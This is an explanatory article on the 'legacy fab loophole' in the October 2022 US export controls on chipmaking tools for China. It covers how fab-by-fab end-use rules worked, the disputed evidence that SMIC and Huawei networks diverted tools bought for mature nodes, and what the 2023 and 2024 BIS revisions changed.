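# The "legacy fab loophole" in the October 2022 US chipmaking-tool controls

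## How the October 2022 rule decided which fabs could buy which tools

The "legacy fab loophole" is critics' name for a gap in the US export controls on chipmaking tools for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses, introduced those controls on 7 October 2022. It wanted to keep China from making advanced chips without restricting most of the trade in tools for older chips. A few machines needed a licence for any Chinese buyer. For nearly all other tools, the need for a licence depended on what the receiving factory made, and a factory that made only older chips could usually buy without one. Critics objected that the same machines can often make both older and advanced chips, so a Chinese firm could order them for a factory that it said made only older chips and then use them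 for advanced ones.

### Fabs, nodes and tools

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and one company may run several fabs on one site. The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, named in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 14 nm and 7 nm. The number no longer matches any length on the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. For logic chips, the kind that compute, a "mature" or "legacy" node is usually 28 nm or above. At around 16 or 14 nm, most chipmakers also switched from flat (planar) transistors to ones with a raised fin, called FinFETs. Memory makers instead classify DRAM, a computer's working memory, by half-pitch, which is half the spacing between neighbouring lines. They classify NAND, the memory in storage drives, by the number of stacked layers of cells.

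Fabs make chips at every node by repeating a few kinds of step. Deposition tools add a thin film to the wafer, lithography tools print a pattern on it with light, and etching tools remove the material the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines implant ions, clean the wafer or measure the result. Moving to a finer node mostly means adding more of these steps and controlling them more tightly, so much of the same equipment is used at both older and finer nodes.

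*In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites unnamed industry sources who said that tool reuse between the 14 nm and 10 nm generations, known in the trade as "capex recycling", is sometimes higher than 90 percent. That figure describes neighbouring generations, and its sources are anonymous, so it does not settle how much of a 28 nm line would suit 7 nm. On that longer jump, the paper quotes Dylan Patel, Afzal Ahmad and Myron Xie of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, who wrote that most deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring tools for 7 nm can plausibly be used for 28 nm too.

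Chip generations differ most clearly in lithography. EUV machines, which print with 13.5 nm light, are for advanced nodes. DUV immersion machines, which print with 193 nm light through water, can be used at mature nodes, and also at advanced ones if the fab exposes the same layer several times. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018 without EUV.

### The "uniquely required" test of 2020

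Before October 2022, the US government had already tried to separate advanced chipmaking tools from the rest, at first based on the tool itself. In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of logic chips, on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) required sellers to get a licence to send SMIC or any of ten related companies any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Officials would presume denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and would judge everything else case by case.

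Hardly any tool met that description, because nearly all the equipment in the fab also worked at 14 nm and so was not uniquely required for 10 nm. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, and according to CSIS, the Commerce Department frequently approved them because its reviewers were applying the text as written. According to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites, officials approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. These licences permitted sales but do not prove that the sales took place. Some tools were not reviewed at all, because American firms built them in places such as Singapore and Malaysia and they did not count as US-origin.

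CSIS's sources said that officials became stricter after August 2021, typically denying nearly all license applications for SMIC's most advanced sites. But the wording itself definitely blocked little besides EUV, where the US had little to withhold. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of complete EUV machines, so blocking those sales took a decision by the Dutch government.

### What the October 2022 rule controlled

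In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) listed only a few tools that needed a licence for any buyer in China, whatever the fab made. The list, a new US export control classification called ECCN 3B090, describes eleven kinds of deposition equipment in technical detail. They include equipment for electroplating cobalt, and chemical vapour deposition equipment that can fill a structure with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void larger than 3 nm. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Thea Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, described them as tools that are essential for high-end chips and that only the United States produces.

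Most other machines kept their existing export classifications. Plasma etchers, for instance, stayed in ECCN 3B991, which BIS controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Exporters therefore needed a licence to ship them to Iran, North Korea or Syria, but not to China unless another part of the regulations applied.

The other part was a new section, § 744.23. Under it, nobody could send an item subject to the EAR to China without a licence if they knew that it was for developing or producing chips at a fab there that makes any of the following:

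- logic chips with a non-planar transistor architecture, or at a production node of 16/14 nm or less;
- NAND memory chips with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM chips at a production node of 18 nm half-pitch or less.

This end-use control was much broader than the 3B090 list because it covered every item subject to the EAR, including spare parts and software. It also applied to the whole fab, so an etcher for a 28 nm line needed a licence if the same fab also made 14 nm chips. A logic fab was covered if it met either the transistor criterion or the node criterion, so giving a FinFET process a larger node number did not exempt it.

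Under a separate clause, a seller also needed a licence if it knew that an item was going to a chip fab in China but did not know whether the fab crossed any of the thresholds. This clause covered fewer goods, only those in product groups B to E of the control list's electronics category (production and test equipment, materials, software and technology). A further clause restricted supplies for making chipmaking tools inside China.

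No licence exception overrode § 744.23, and BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. The main relief was for foreign-owned fabs. If the owner was headquartered in the United States or in a country in the regulations' groups A:5 or A:6, which are mostly US allies, BIS would decide case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans. As drafted, this relief covered fabs that the seller knew to be past the thresholds, but not fabs whose node was unknown.

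The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the chipmaking clauses of § 744.23 to bring in 25 more licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced computing chips. BIS would have expected far more than 25 if it had meant to review tool sales one by one, so it presumably assumed that most sales would either go ahead without a licence or not happen.

The last part of the rule restricted what "US persons" could do. These are US citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals such as refugees, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Some tools fall outside the EAR because a foreign firm makes them abroad with little or no American content. BIS therefore required US persons to get a licence to ship or service such items, or to facilitate their shipment, if they knew that the items were for a fab past the same thresholds.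 The unknown-node clause applied here as well. So an American engineer at a foreign toolmaker needed a licence to service its machines in a 14 nm fab, but this part of the rule did not apply to a foreign colleague working abroad.

### What the seller had to know

Almost all of this depended on what the seller knew at the time of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "knowledge" to include both positive knowledge of a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", which officials may infer when someone consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. A seller who deliberately ignores signs of diversion therefore has knowledge, but one who merely thinks diversion is possible does not. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with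 "more likely than not", which looks like an easier standard for the government to meet, but the regulations still use the older wording.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains how far a seller must look into a sale in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. A firm first checks for red flags, meaning circumstances that suggest an improper use, buyer or destination. If it finds none, it may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to "go behind" it. If it finds some, it must inquire, and if the answers do not resolve them, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. It may not "self-blind", for example by having its sales staff steer customers away from discussing end use. In 2022 the official list held fourteen red flags. The only one that mentioned chipmaking tools concerned shipments to a country without an electronics industry, so it did not apply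 to China. BIS later added flags about chip fabs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security asked somewhat more of sellers under § 744.23. In the preamble to the rule, it called it best practice to obtain an end-use statement, in which the customer declares what the item is for, and added that sellers should also evaluate all other available information. CSIS judged this significantly stricter than the due diligence Commerce usually expects. Kendler told exporters to watch, for example, for cases where equipment they know is specially designed for restricted production is ordered for a fab that supposedly does none. This warning is useful for specialised machines, but an order for an etcher that suits both 28 nm and 7 nm doesn't show which the fab will produce. The seller then has only the customer's statement and what it can find out about the site.

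### Each building counted separately

The rule referred to a semiconductor fabrication "facility", and exporters wanted to know how much of a site that meant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted on 28 October, using the regulations' general definition of a facility as a building or outdoor area. Asked about a company campus with 14 nm work in one building and 28 nm work in another, BIS answered that each building is a separate facility. If a restricted and an unrestricted line share a building, the control applies to the whole building.

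The rule applied to each building separately. Where several buildings shared an address or belonged to the same legal entity, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted sellers to do enough due diligence to ensure that their item was only for unrestricted production. Sellers could also ask the agency for an advisory opinion on a particular fab. *Just the Facts*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, said that a sale "may be okay" after such checks unless the customer was in the same building as a restricted fab. The same sale could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on which of two neighbouring buildings received the item.

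### One etcher, three buildings

Suppose an American toolmaker receives three orders for the same plasma etcher, which is classified under ECCN 3B991. The buyers are Chinese-owned companies that are not on the Entity List.

The first order is for an etcher to be used in a building that makes 7 nm logic chips. These chips are more advanced than the 16/14 nm threshold, so the sale needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The requirement applies if the toolmaker knows that the building makes such chips, or is aware of a high probability that it does, even if the toolmaker doesn't know which chips the etcher will work on.

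The second sale is for a building that makes 28 nm planar logic chips and nothing more advanced, so the sale needs no licence and no official reviews it beforehand. The toolmaker must still know that the building stays outside the thresholds. It usually learns this from the customer's end-use statement and its own checks, and it may rely on them if they turn up no red flags.

The third order is for a building whose node the toolmaker cannot establish. This sale also needs a licence, again with a presumption of denial, because etchers belong to group B of the electronics category and the toolmaker knows the building is a chip fab in China but not what it makes.

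The second and third cases differ only in what the seller knows, most of which comes from the buyer. A customer that will not name its node is unlikely to get the etcher, while one that credibly names 28 nm can buy it. If that statement is false but the seller did not know, the seller has not broken § 744.23. The section also covers transfers within China, so a buyer that later moves the etcher to the 7 nm building without a licence breaks the rule. CSIS questioned how much leverage the US government would have over companies that use already-installed machines for a forbidden purpose.

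The answer for the second building would be different if the buyer were SMIC or one of its ten listed affiliates. The 2020 listing still applied to them, so the toolmaker would need a licence even for 28 nm production. Officials would then review the order in advance, case by case, but they too would have to decide whether to believe the 28 nm claim.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately left the second building alone. In the preamble, it acknowledged that chipmaking tools also produce chips for communications, health care and transport. Kendler told exporters that BIS had "scoped these measures narrowly", to the chips, equipment, activities and entities of greatest national security concern, to minimize the impact on commercial activity and avoid disrupting global supply chains.

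## The evidence that tools bought for mature nodes reached advanced production

Chinese buyers' statements to toolmakers about their fabs became a public controversy after the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on 29 August 2023. SMIC had made the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7 nm process. Both companies were on the Entity List, and by CSIS's account US officials had designed the October 2022 rule to push Chinese chipmaking back to before 14 nm, a less advanced process than the one SMIC used. Huawei launched the phone while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China, and Chinese state media presented it as proof that the sanctions had failed.

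SMIC must have used American technology to make the chip. Industry experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced tools that a 7 nm fab needs. But the criticism of the October 2022 rule depends on when SMIC bought the tools and what it told the sellers, and nobody can tell either from the chip.

### What the critics alleged

Two weeks after the launch, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan and others were selling China basically every tool they offered. They said SMIC was telling these firms that the tools were for 28 nm and then using them for 7 nm, and that it was expanding its 28 nm production by much less than it claimed. They gave no source for this in the article, but CSIS noted that elsewhere they had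 cited "rumors from China".

Patel repeated the argument in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a podcast with the analyst Doug O'Laughlin. O'Laughlin called it a "giant loophole" that most tools sold for older nodes also work at the leading edge. Patel put more weight on shell companies and on licences, which he said officials handed out "like candy".

In *Tech War or Phony War* (2023), Fuller, who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, also attributed SMIC's chip for Huawei directly to loose licensing in the year after October 2022. Gregory Allen was more cautious in the CSIS paper. He concluded that the end-use controls were not working as intended, but treated the claim that SMIC had lied to its suppliers as an allegation for the US government to investigate.

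The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, argued in its March submission on the US government's AI Action Plan that BIS has too little money, staff and modern technology to enforce its rules. It calculated that smugglers could import 100,000 advanced chips by setting up 60 shell companies that each ordered up to the 1,700 chips allowed without a licence. If BIS cannot keep track of shell companies buying chips, it would presumably also struggle to track those buying chipmaking tools, but the submission covers exports of AI chips and does not discuss tools or legacy fabs.

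These critics have no common name for the problem. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wrote of a loophole that gives China "unchecked access to previous-generation equipment", while *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), is about lithography machines in particular. "Legacy fab loophole" is a convenient label for the complaint about mature-node declarations, not an established term.

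The evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than there are publications. Patel co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article, spoke on ChinaTalk and was one of the writers CSIS quoted at length. Allen and Fuller did their own interviews but do not name the people they interviewed.

### False statements at the time of purchase

The simplest version of the charge is that a buyer says a tool is for 28 nm and then installs it on a 7 nm line. The seller could lawfully rely on the buyer's statement if its own checks raised no doubts. According to a summary of BIS guidance in the National Law Review, American sellers' checks should cover public information, proprietary market data and the item's capability. Officials could also question SMIC's orders, because sales to SMIC needed a licence.

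A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that BIS was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. Fuller also wrote that SMIC ordered equipment ostensibly for its older fabs even when only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use it.

This is a different failure from the one SemiAnalysis described. If a tool suits both mature and advanced nodes, the order does not reveal the buyer's lie, and the weakness is in the rule. But an order for a tool that is only plausible at an advanced node is a warning, and the existing rule should have stopped the sale. Fuller does not name the machines, so outsiders cannot check which failure occurred.

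CSIS heard something similar about CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, which was reportedly spending hundreds of millions of dollars on equipment for older memory chips. One industry analyst said the mix of tools made little sense for that purpose and much more sense for DRAM past the US threshold. Another source said CXMT was open about its advanced plans with its Dutch and Japanese suppliers. If both are right, CXMT was giving its American suppliers a different account. Order lists could confirm this, but CSIS did not publish any.

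Toolmakers might also learn how their tools are being used after the sale, because their engineers maintain the machines. Patel gave the example of a customer asking for help depositing a 36 nm copper line. He said TSMC's 7 nm process uses lines of that size and no 14 nm process does, so the engineer should know what the fab is making. But O'Laughlin said a toolmaker's Chinese service staff might do this work, and he did not know how much they passed on. The October 2022 rule probably made such discoveries rarer. According to American Affairs, it forced Applied Materials, KLA and Lam to pull their US personnel out of facilities in China, particularly those of SMIC, CXMT and the NAND maker YMTC.

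### Moving the tool or upgrading the fab

A buyer can also state its plans truthfully and change them later. It might move an etcher from a 28 nm building to a 7 nm one, or convert the 28 nm building itself. The seller has done nothing wrong if it did not expect the change, but it could not safely ignore a conversion plan it had read about.

CSIS wrote that several Chinese chipmakers had built fabs explicitly intending to start at 28 nm and later shift to more advanced nodes. Its example is a February 2021 report in a Chinese news outlet about "Huahong Factory No. 6" in Shanghai, which would start at 28 nm and eventually make 40,000 wafers a month at 14 nm. CSIS describes this fab as SMIC's, but Fuller lists what appears to be the same one, Huali's Sixth Fab, under Hua Hong, a rival Chinese chipmaker, and gives its technology as 28 to 14 nm. The plan is therefore decent evidence that Chinese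 firms treat 28 nm fabs as upgradable, but poor evidence about SMIC. It also predates the October 2022 rule.

The evidence is thinner for tools that are moved after delivery. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that suppliers can deliver tools to a warehouse and the buyer can later move them into any fab, restricted or not. They did not trace a particular machine. Ball (2025) told the US House of Representatives that Chinese firms buy ASML's NXT:1980i, a DUV immersion machine, for legacy production and then either stockpile it, which would be legal, or divert it to more advanced lines.

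Inspectors could settle many such cases by visiting the fab and looking for the machine. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that officials had limited capacity to do this. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China* quotes the commission as saying that importers could often buy equipment "if they claim it is being used on an older production line". The commission was describing how easy it would be to cheat, not reporting that anyone had.

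### The SMIC wafer bridge

A firm with two neighbouring fabs may not need to move a tool between them, because it can move the wafers instead. In a 2024 article, Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed automated track that carries wafers between the buildings. One building makes advanced logic for AI chips and is covered by the Entity List. The other is declared to run only older processes and can import tools that suit both older and advanced processes. Patel and colleagues wrote that, for production purposes, the two buildings form a continuous cleanroom and are effectively one fab.

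If the advanced building were short of etchers, the chipmaker could send a half-finished 7 nm wafer over the bridge, etch it next door and bring it back for the next step. The etcher would stay where the buyer had said it would be. Because BIS counted each building separately, a toolmaker that had found only mature production in the second building could supply it. The toolmaker could hardly justify the sale on those grounds if it knew that 7 nm wafers were coming over for processing. BIS later addressed wafer bridges directly.

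Patel and colleagues did not report that anyone had seen advanced wafers cross the bridge. They asked whether readers believed that the buildings shared nothing. The question is fair, since a bridge costs money and SMIC presumably built it to carry something. But it could also carry mature wafers between two mature lines, or serve parts of the process that use no American tools. The bridge shows that SMIC could easily share restricted capacity, but how often it did so is unknown.

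### Affiliates, neighbours and shell companies

A company on the Entity List might also buy tools through an unlisted one. If a shell company takes delivery and passes the tool to the listed firm, the transfer breaks US law, although CSIS notes that the seller is not necessarily at fault if the shell deceived it. An unlisted sister company might instead install the tool in its own mature fab. That sale needs no licence, even if the same people control both companies, unless the seller knows of a restricted use.

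CSIS's industry sources said SMIC used a network of shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters. Several said the Commerce Department had failed to identify all of these companies, and one said it had also failed to identify all of YMTC's. Fuller wrote that third-party vendors, some of them likely SMIC subsidiaries, ordered spare parts for the advanced Shanghai fab, and that one vendor was next to SMIC's fab in Beijing. On ChinaTalk, Patel said some of the new companies buying tools were real and others were fronts for SMIC. None of these sources published a shipping record.

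The largest alleged network is Huawei's. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei controls a group of companies that make chips, chipmaking tools and materials, many of which are not on the Entity List. One of these unlisted companies, Pengjin High-Tech, works on gallium nitride chips, which are used in power supplies and radio equipment. It was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which makes advanced logic chips and is on the Entity List. Another unlisted company, Pensun, was building a fab next to SMIC's in Shenzhen.

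SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before and up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. It would rank second, behind TSMC, if SMIC and CXMT were included.

The corporate links and satellite pictures are more concrete than anything offered for the 28 nm claim, and they make it hard to treat Pengjin or Pensun as ordinary independent customers. They do not show a tool moving across the street, and the $7.3 billion would include many tools that stayed with their buyers. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reported that substitute companies could receive American tools that restricted Chinese companies could not. This lasted until BIS restricted the substitutes too, which in some cases may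 not have happened until December 2024. The finding supports the complaint that listing came too late, but it also means that many of the sales were probably legal when the toolmakers made them.

### Parts and whole machines

CSIS's sources disagreed about how much diversion took place. One said that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant" even after October 2022, and that SMIC and other advanced chipmakers were intentionally violating the end-use controls. Others said that rumours about the diversion of complete machines were entirely false, and that third parties, not American firms, were diverting the parts. CSIS reported that nobody had provided proof for or against any of these claims.

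Both accounts accept that parts were reaching places where they should not go, but they disagree about complete machines. SemiAnalysis said SMIC was buying complete machines for 28 nm and using them for 7 nm, and this form of diversion made the loophole famous. In the interviews, the diversion of parts is better supported. Parts still matter a lot, because a fab cannot keep its older machines running without them.

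### How SMIC could have made the chip without diversion

SMIC may have bought the tools before the October 2022 controls. It was producing 14 nm chips by 2019, and a 14 nm line contains most of what a 7 nm line needs. By July 2022 it was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining, and it had been working on the process for the Mate 60 Pro since at least early 2020. The strongest version of this claim, from an interview in The Wire China, is that SMIC already had all the necessary equipment working in its fabs before 7 October 2022.

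That is enough to explain the phone, but it explains SMIC's expansion less well. An industry source told CSIS that SMIC's two advanced Shanghai fabs could process 35,000 wafers a month in 2023, about a third of them at 7 nm. Other sources expected 50,000 by the end of 2024. SMIC might have had some of the tools for this expansion in storage, since it had been buying heavily for years, but it probably needed new deliveries too.

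Many of those deliveries could legally come from US allies. Japan's controls took effect only in late July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September, and until 1 January 2024 Dutch firms could still complete deliveries they already had licences for. In their 2023 article, Patel and colleagues themselves calculated how far SMIC could get with DUV machines that the rules still allowed. They had heard that its first 7 nm fab would have 15, and they assumed that each machine could expose 165 layers an hour, half of ASML's advertised rate, and that each wafer needed 60 such exposures. Fifteen machines running nonstop for 30 days would expose about 1.78 million layers, enough for roughly 29,700 wafers. They concluded that SMIC could reach 30,000 wafers a month without taking tools from its older fabs.

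By the critics' own numbers, SMIC did not need to divert lithography machines. The question is about American etching, deposition and measuring tools, and even some of these had legal substitutes that a fab could get without lying about its node. Tokyo Electron sells many of the same kinds of tools, and CSIS's sources said that South Korean firms were supplying parts and training. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Lam could legally sell an advanced logic fab in China an etch chamber made in Malaysia, provided that no US persons were involved. McGuire (2025) told Congress that exemptions for key allies still left some of the most significant gaps in the controls. As late as 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls*, Dutch and Japanese companies could service machines in advanced Chinese fabs while American companies could not.

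China was also genuinely expanding its mature capacity. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* put China's share of world legacy chip production at around 31 percent at the end of 2023, up from 17 percent in 2015. SMIC had announced four new fabs for mature chips since 2020, enough to more than triple its output, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake*. CSIS also said that SMIC had a large and growing set of 28 nm customers. Many orders for 28 nm tools must therefore have been honest. But these orders would also make diversion harder to detect, and the growth in mature capacity does not make diversion less likely.

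### Why the import figures do not settle it

Critics often pointed to China's rapidly growing tool purchases. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023. O'Laughlin was certain that a meaningful share of the tools China was buying was going into SMIC's 7 nm production.

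The increase of about 72 percent in tool imports could reflect Chinese firms buying advanced tools under false pretences, building 28 nm fabs, or hurrying to buy before the Dutch and Japanese controls began. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan, where the American end-use rule mostly did not apply. The totals don't show which fab received a machine or what it was used for. They also leave out parts and materials, where CSIS's sources saw the most diversion.

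Fuller's figures on American companies are more relevant. Applied Materials and Lam sold less to China for nearly three quarters after October 2022, and then Chinese customers bought on a large scale in the third quarter of 2023. Fuller took this as a sign that customers had learned how to obtain approval. The pattern fits his account of loose licensing, but it would also fit growing orders for genuine mature-node fabs.

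### Enforcement cases

A prosecution could provide the evidence that the interviews lack, because investigators can obtain orders, emails and shipping records. However, the prominent case involving SMIC concerned an alleged breach of the 2020 restrictions on the company, not a false mature-node claim under § 744.23. Fuller cites a November 2023 Reuters report that the US Department of Justice was investigating Applied Materials over shipments to SMIC. The investigation apparently began in October 2022, before the new rule, and concerned shipments in 2021 and 2022 that allegedly violated the terms of SMIC's Entity listing.

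SMIC may have broken US law by making the Mate 60 Pro's chip. Under the version of the foreign direct product rule that applies to Huawei, a company that uses American tools to make chips for Huawei needs a US licence, even if it makes them abroad and bought the tools years earlier. Members of Congress alleged that SMIC had violated this rule, and CSIS thought it seemed to have done so. To prove a violation, investigators would have to show who made the chip, with what tools and for whom, but not that SMIC had told its suppliers a 7 nm line was a 28 nm one.

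## What the 2023 and 2024 revisions closed and left open

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published its first revision of the tool controls on 25 October 2023, adding many more tools to the list of those that need a licence for sale to any buyer in China. Its second revision, a larger package released on 2 December 2024, dealt with neighbouring buildings, affiliates and tools built abroad. After both revisions, a toolmaker could still sell an ordinary etcher to an unlisted company's 28 nm fab without a licence.

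### More tools on the countrywide list

The 2023 rule removed ECCN 3B090 and moved most of its contents to two older classifications, 3B001 and 3B002. BIS also added to these classifications tools for growing crystalline silicon layers, etching, annealing and cleaning, more deposition tools, some lithography machines, and equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks. The licence requirement now covered Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, as well as China.

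One of the new entries covers plasma etchers with a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements. Etchers that met none of the new descriptions stayed in ECCN 3B991, where whether they needed a licence still depended on what the fab made.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the tools it added were, with limited exceptions, used only for logic chips at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors. In many entries it replaced "capable of" with "designed for" to avoid covering older equipment. It also dropped one kind of cobalt deposition tool after a commenter pointed out that fabs widely used it at mature nodes such as 65 nm. These choices limited the disruption to ordinary trade. But a list of tools that only advanced fabs need leaves out the tools critics were complaining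 about, which work at both 28 nm and 7 nm.

A listed tool could still go to a mature fab. If the end-use and end-user rules would not have required a licence for the sale, BIS would consider the application case by case instead of presuming denial. Officials would at least see the order before the tool shipped, though they would have to decide whether to believe what the buyer said about its node.

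BIS also relaxed some controls. It would now presume approval of licence applications for a tool if a foreign-made one outside US jurisdiction did the same job. It also exempted individual Americans from the restrictions on US persons if they worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries. For example, an American engineer at a toolmaker in an allied country no longer needed the licence required in 2022 to service its machines in a 14 nm fab.

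### What BIS told sellers about buildings and buyers

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still counted each building separately, but it broadened the term "facility." Some companies had read "semiconductor fabrication facility" as only the cleanroom, so BIS now referred to any facility where production occurs, which could include a building for late-stage engineering. The new wording still excluded buildings used only for developing chips.

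Several companies had asked BIS to publish a list of advanced fabs, because two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS answered that it generally shared their preference for naming companies on the Entity List, but that any list would be incomplete and sellers would still have to do their own checks. It also repeated its 2022 advice that a customer's end-use statement was useful but "not by itself determinative".

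Another commenter warned that Chinese chipmakers might buy tools and then resell them, or a whole production line, to a firm making military products. BIS acknowledged the concern but added no new control. It replied that such transfers already needed authorisation, that toolmakers usually had staff on site, and that Chinese import certificates, which some licences require, helped officials spot diversion. But the 2022 rule had led American toolmakers to withdraw US personnel from some of these fabs, which weakens the point about on-site staff.

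### The lithography calculation

BIS calculates a lithography machine's resolution, roughly the smallest feature it can print, with this formula:

resolution = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. K, which engineers call k1, stands for the quality of the rest of the process, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating. A lower K means finer features.

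The control covers machines that can resolve 45 nm or less, with resolution calculated as K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The 2023 rule set K at 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure. A DUV immersion machine, which uses 193 nm light and typically has an aperture of 1.35, then has a calculated resolution of about 36 nm and is covered. With a K of 0.35, the result would be about 50 nm and the machine would fall outside the control. A dry 193 nm machine with an aperture of 0.93 is still not covered, because its resolution is about 52 nm even with a K of 0.25.

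A resolution test alone would catch immersion machines in general, including those that fabs use for mature chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a second test, overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed. Overlay matters most when a fab exposes one layer several times to get finer lines. If the second set of lines should fall 20 nm from the first but is 2 nm off, the gaps become 18 nm and 22 nm. BIS set two overlay bands, one for machines at 1.5 nm or less and one for those above 1.5 nm and up to 2.4 nm.

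Both bands were on the countrywide list, but the list applied only to machines under US jurisdiction, and the leading supplier, ASML, is Dutch. In most cases, a foreign-made product falls under US rules only if more than 25 percent of its value is controlled US content. BIS kept the 25 percent threshold for the first band, presumably because the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 already covered those machines. It set the threshold for the second band at zero, so any controlled US content brought a machine under US rules.

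The zero threshold applied only if the machine was going to be used for advanced logic chips and the exporting country did not control such machines itself. A footnote to the rule names Japan, which had put immersion lithography and other advanced tools on its control list for all destinations in July 2023. The footnote does not name the Netherlands, although the Dutch controls had begun in September, which suggests that they did not cover machines in the second band.

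So for foreign machines in the second band, the US licence requirement still depended on the receiving fab's node. ASML would need a licence to send one to a 7 nm logic fab, but not to a 28 nm fab or even an advanced DRAM fab, unless the machine exceeded the ordinary US-content threshold. Critics had already identified this dependence on the fab's node as a weakness in the 2022 rule, and it was now part of the control on one of the most important machines.

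### The December 2024 package

The main rule of the second revision was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It introduced controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024).

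Allen's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by CSIS, divides the tools into two groups. BIS restricted "advanced node equipment" for all of China. Its additions to this group included tools for making the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that feeds data to AI chips. BIS kept "node-agnostic equipment", which both mature and advanced fabs can use, under controls that depend on the buyer or the use. It also expanded this second group, for example with more ion implantation tools, partly to make repeated DUV exposures harder.

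Two new foreign direct product rules extended US control to tools built abroad. The first covers the advanced tools, for any buyer in China. The second covers a much longer list, including ordinary etchers, but only for companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis counted sixteen such companies, nine newly listed. A tool can fall under either rule merely because it contains a chip made with American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumed every chip was made that way, so any tool containing a chip raised a red flag.

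The countrywide rule did not apply to exporters in 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, or in any other country with equivalent controls. South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel were not among the 33. CSIS said the new approach ended all debate about whether US controls applied to a tool that an American firm built in Malaysia, which is true of an advanced tool, or of any tool on the longer list that was going to a Footnote 5 company. But on the text of the two rules, an ordinary Malaysian-built etcher with little American content appears to stay outside the controls if the buyer has no Footnote 5 designation, even if the buyer's fab makes advanced chips.

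BIS also moved the second overlay band to a new classification, ECCN 3B993, which the Footnote 5 rule covers but the countrywide rule does not. Government sources told CSIS that the countrywide threshold was set at about the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i. Older models such as the NXT:1980i were below it.

### Red flags for connected fabs and familiar customers

The package added eight red flags to the guidance for exporters, and several match routes that critics had described. One applies when a supposedly mature fab orders equipment designed for advanced chips. Another covers orders from a distributor that has no factory. A third covers requests to service a tool altered for more advanced use since its export. Two more deal with successor companies. One of these applies when a new customer shares senior managers or lead engineers with a listed firm, and the other when a new customer requests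 an item that the supplier had designed for a listed firm.

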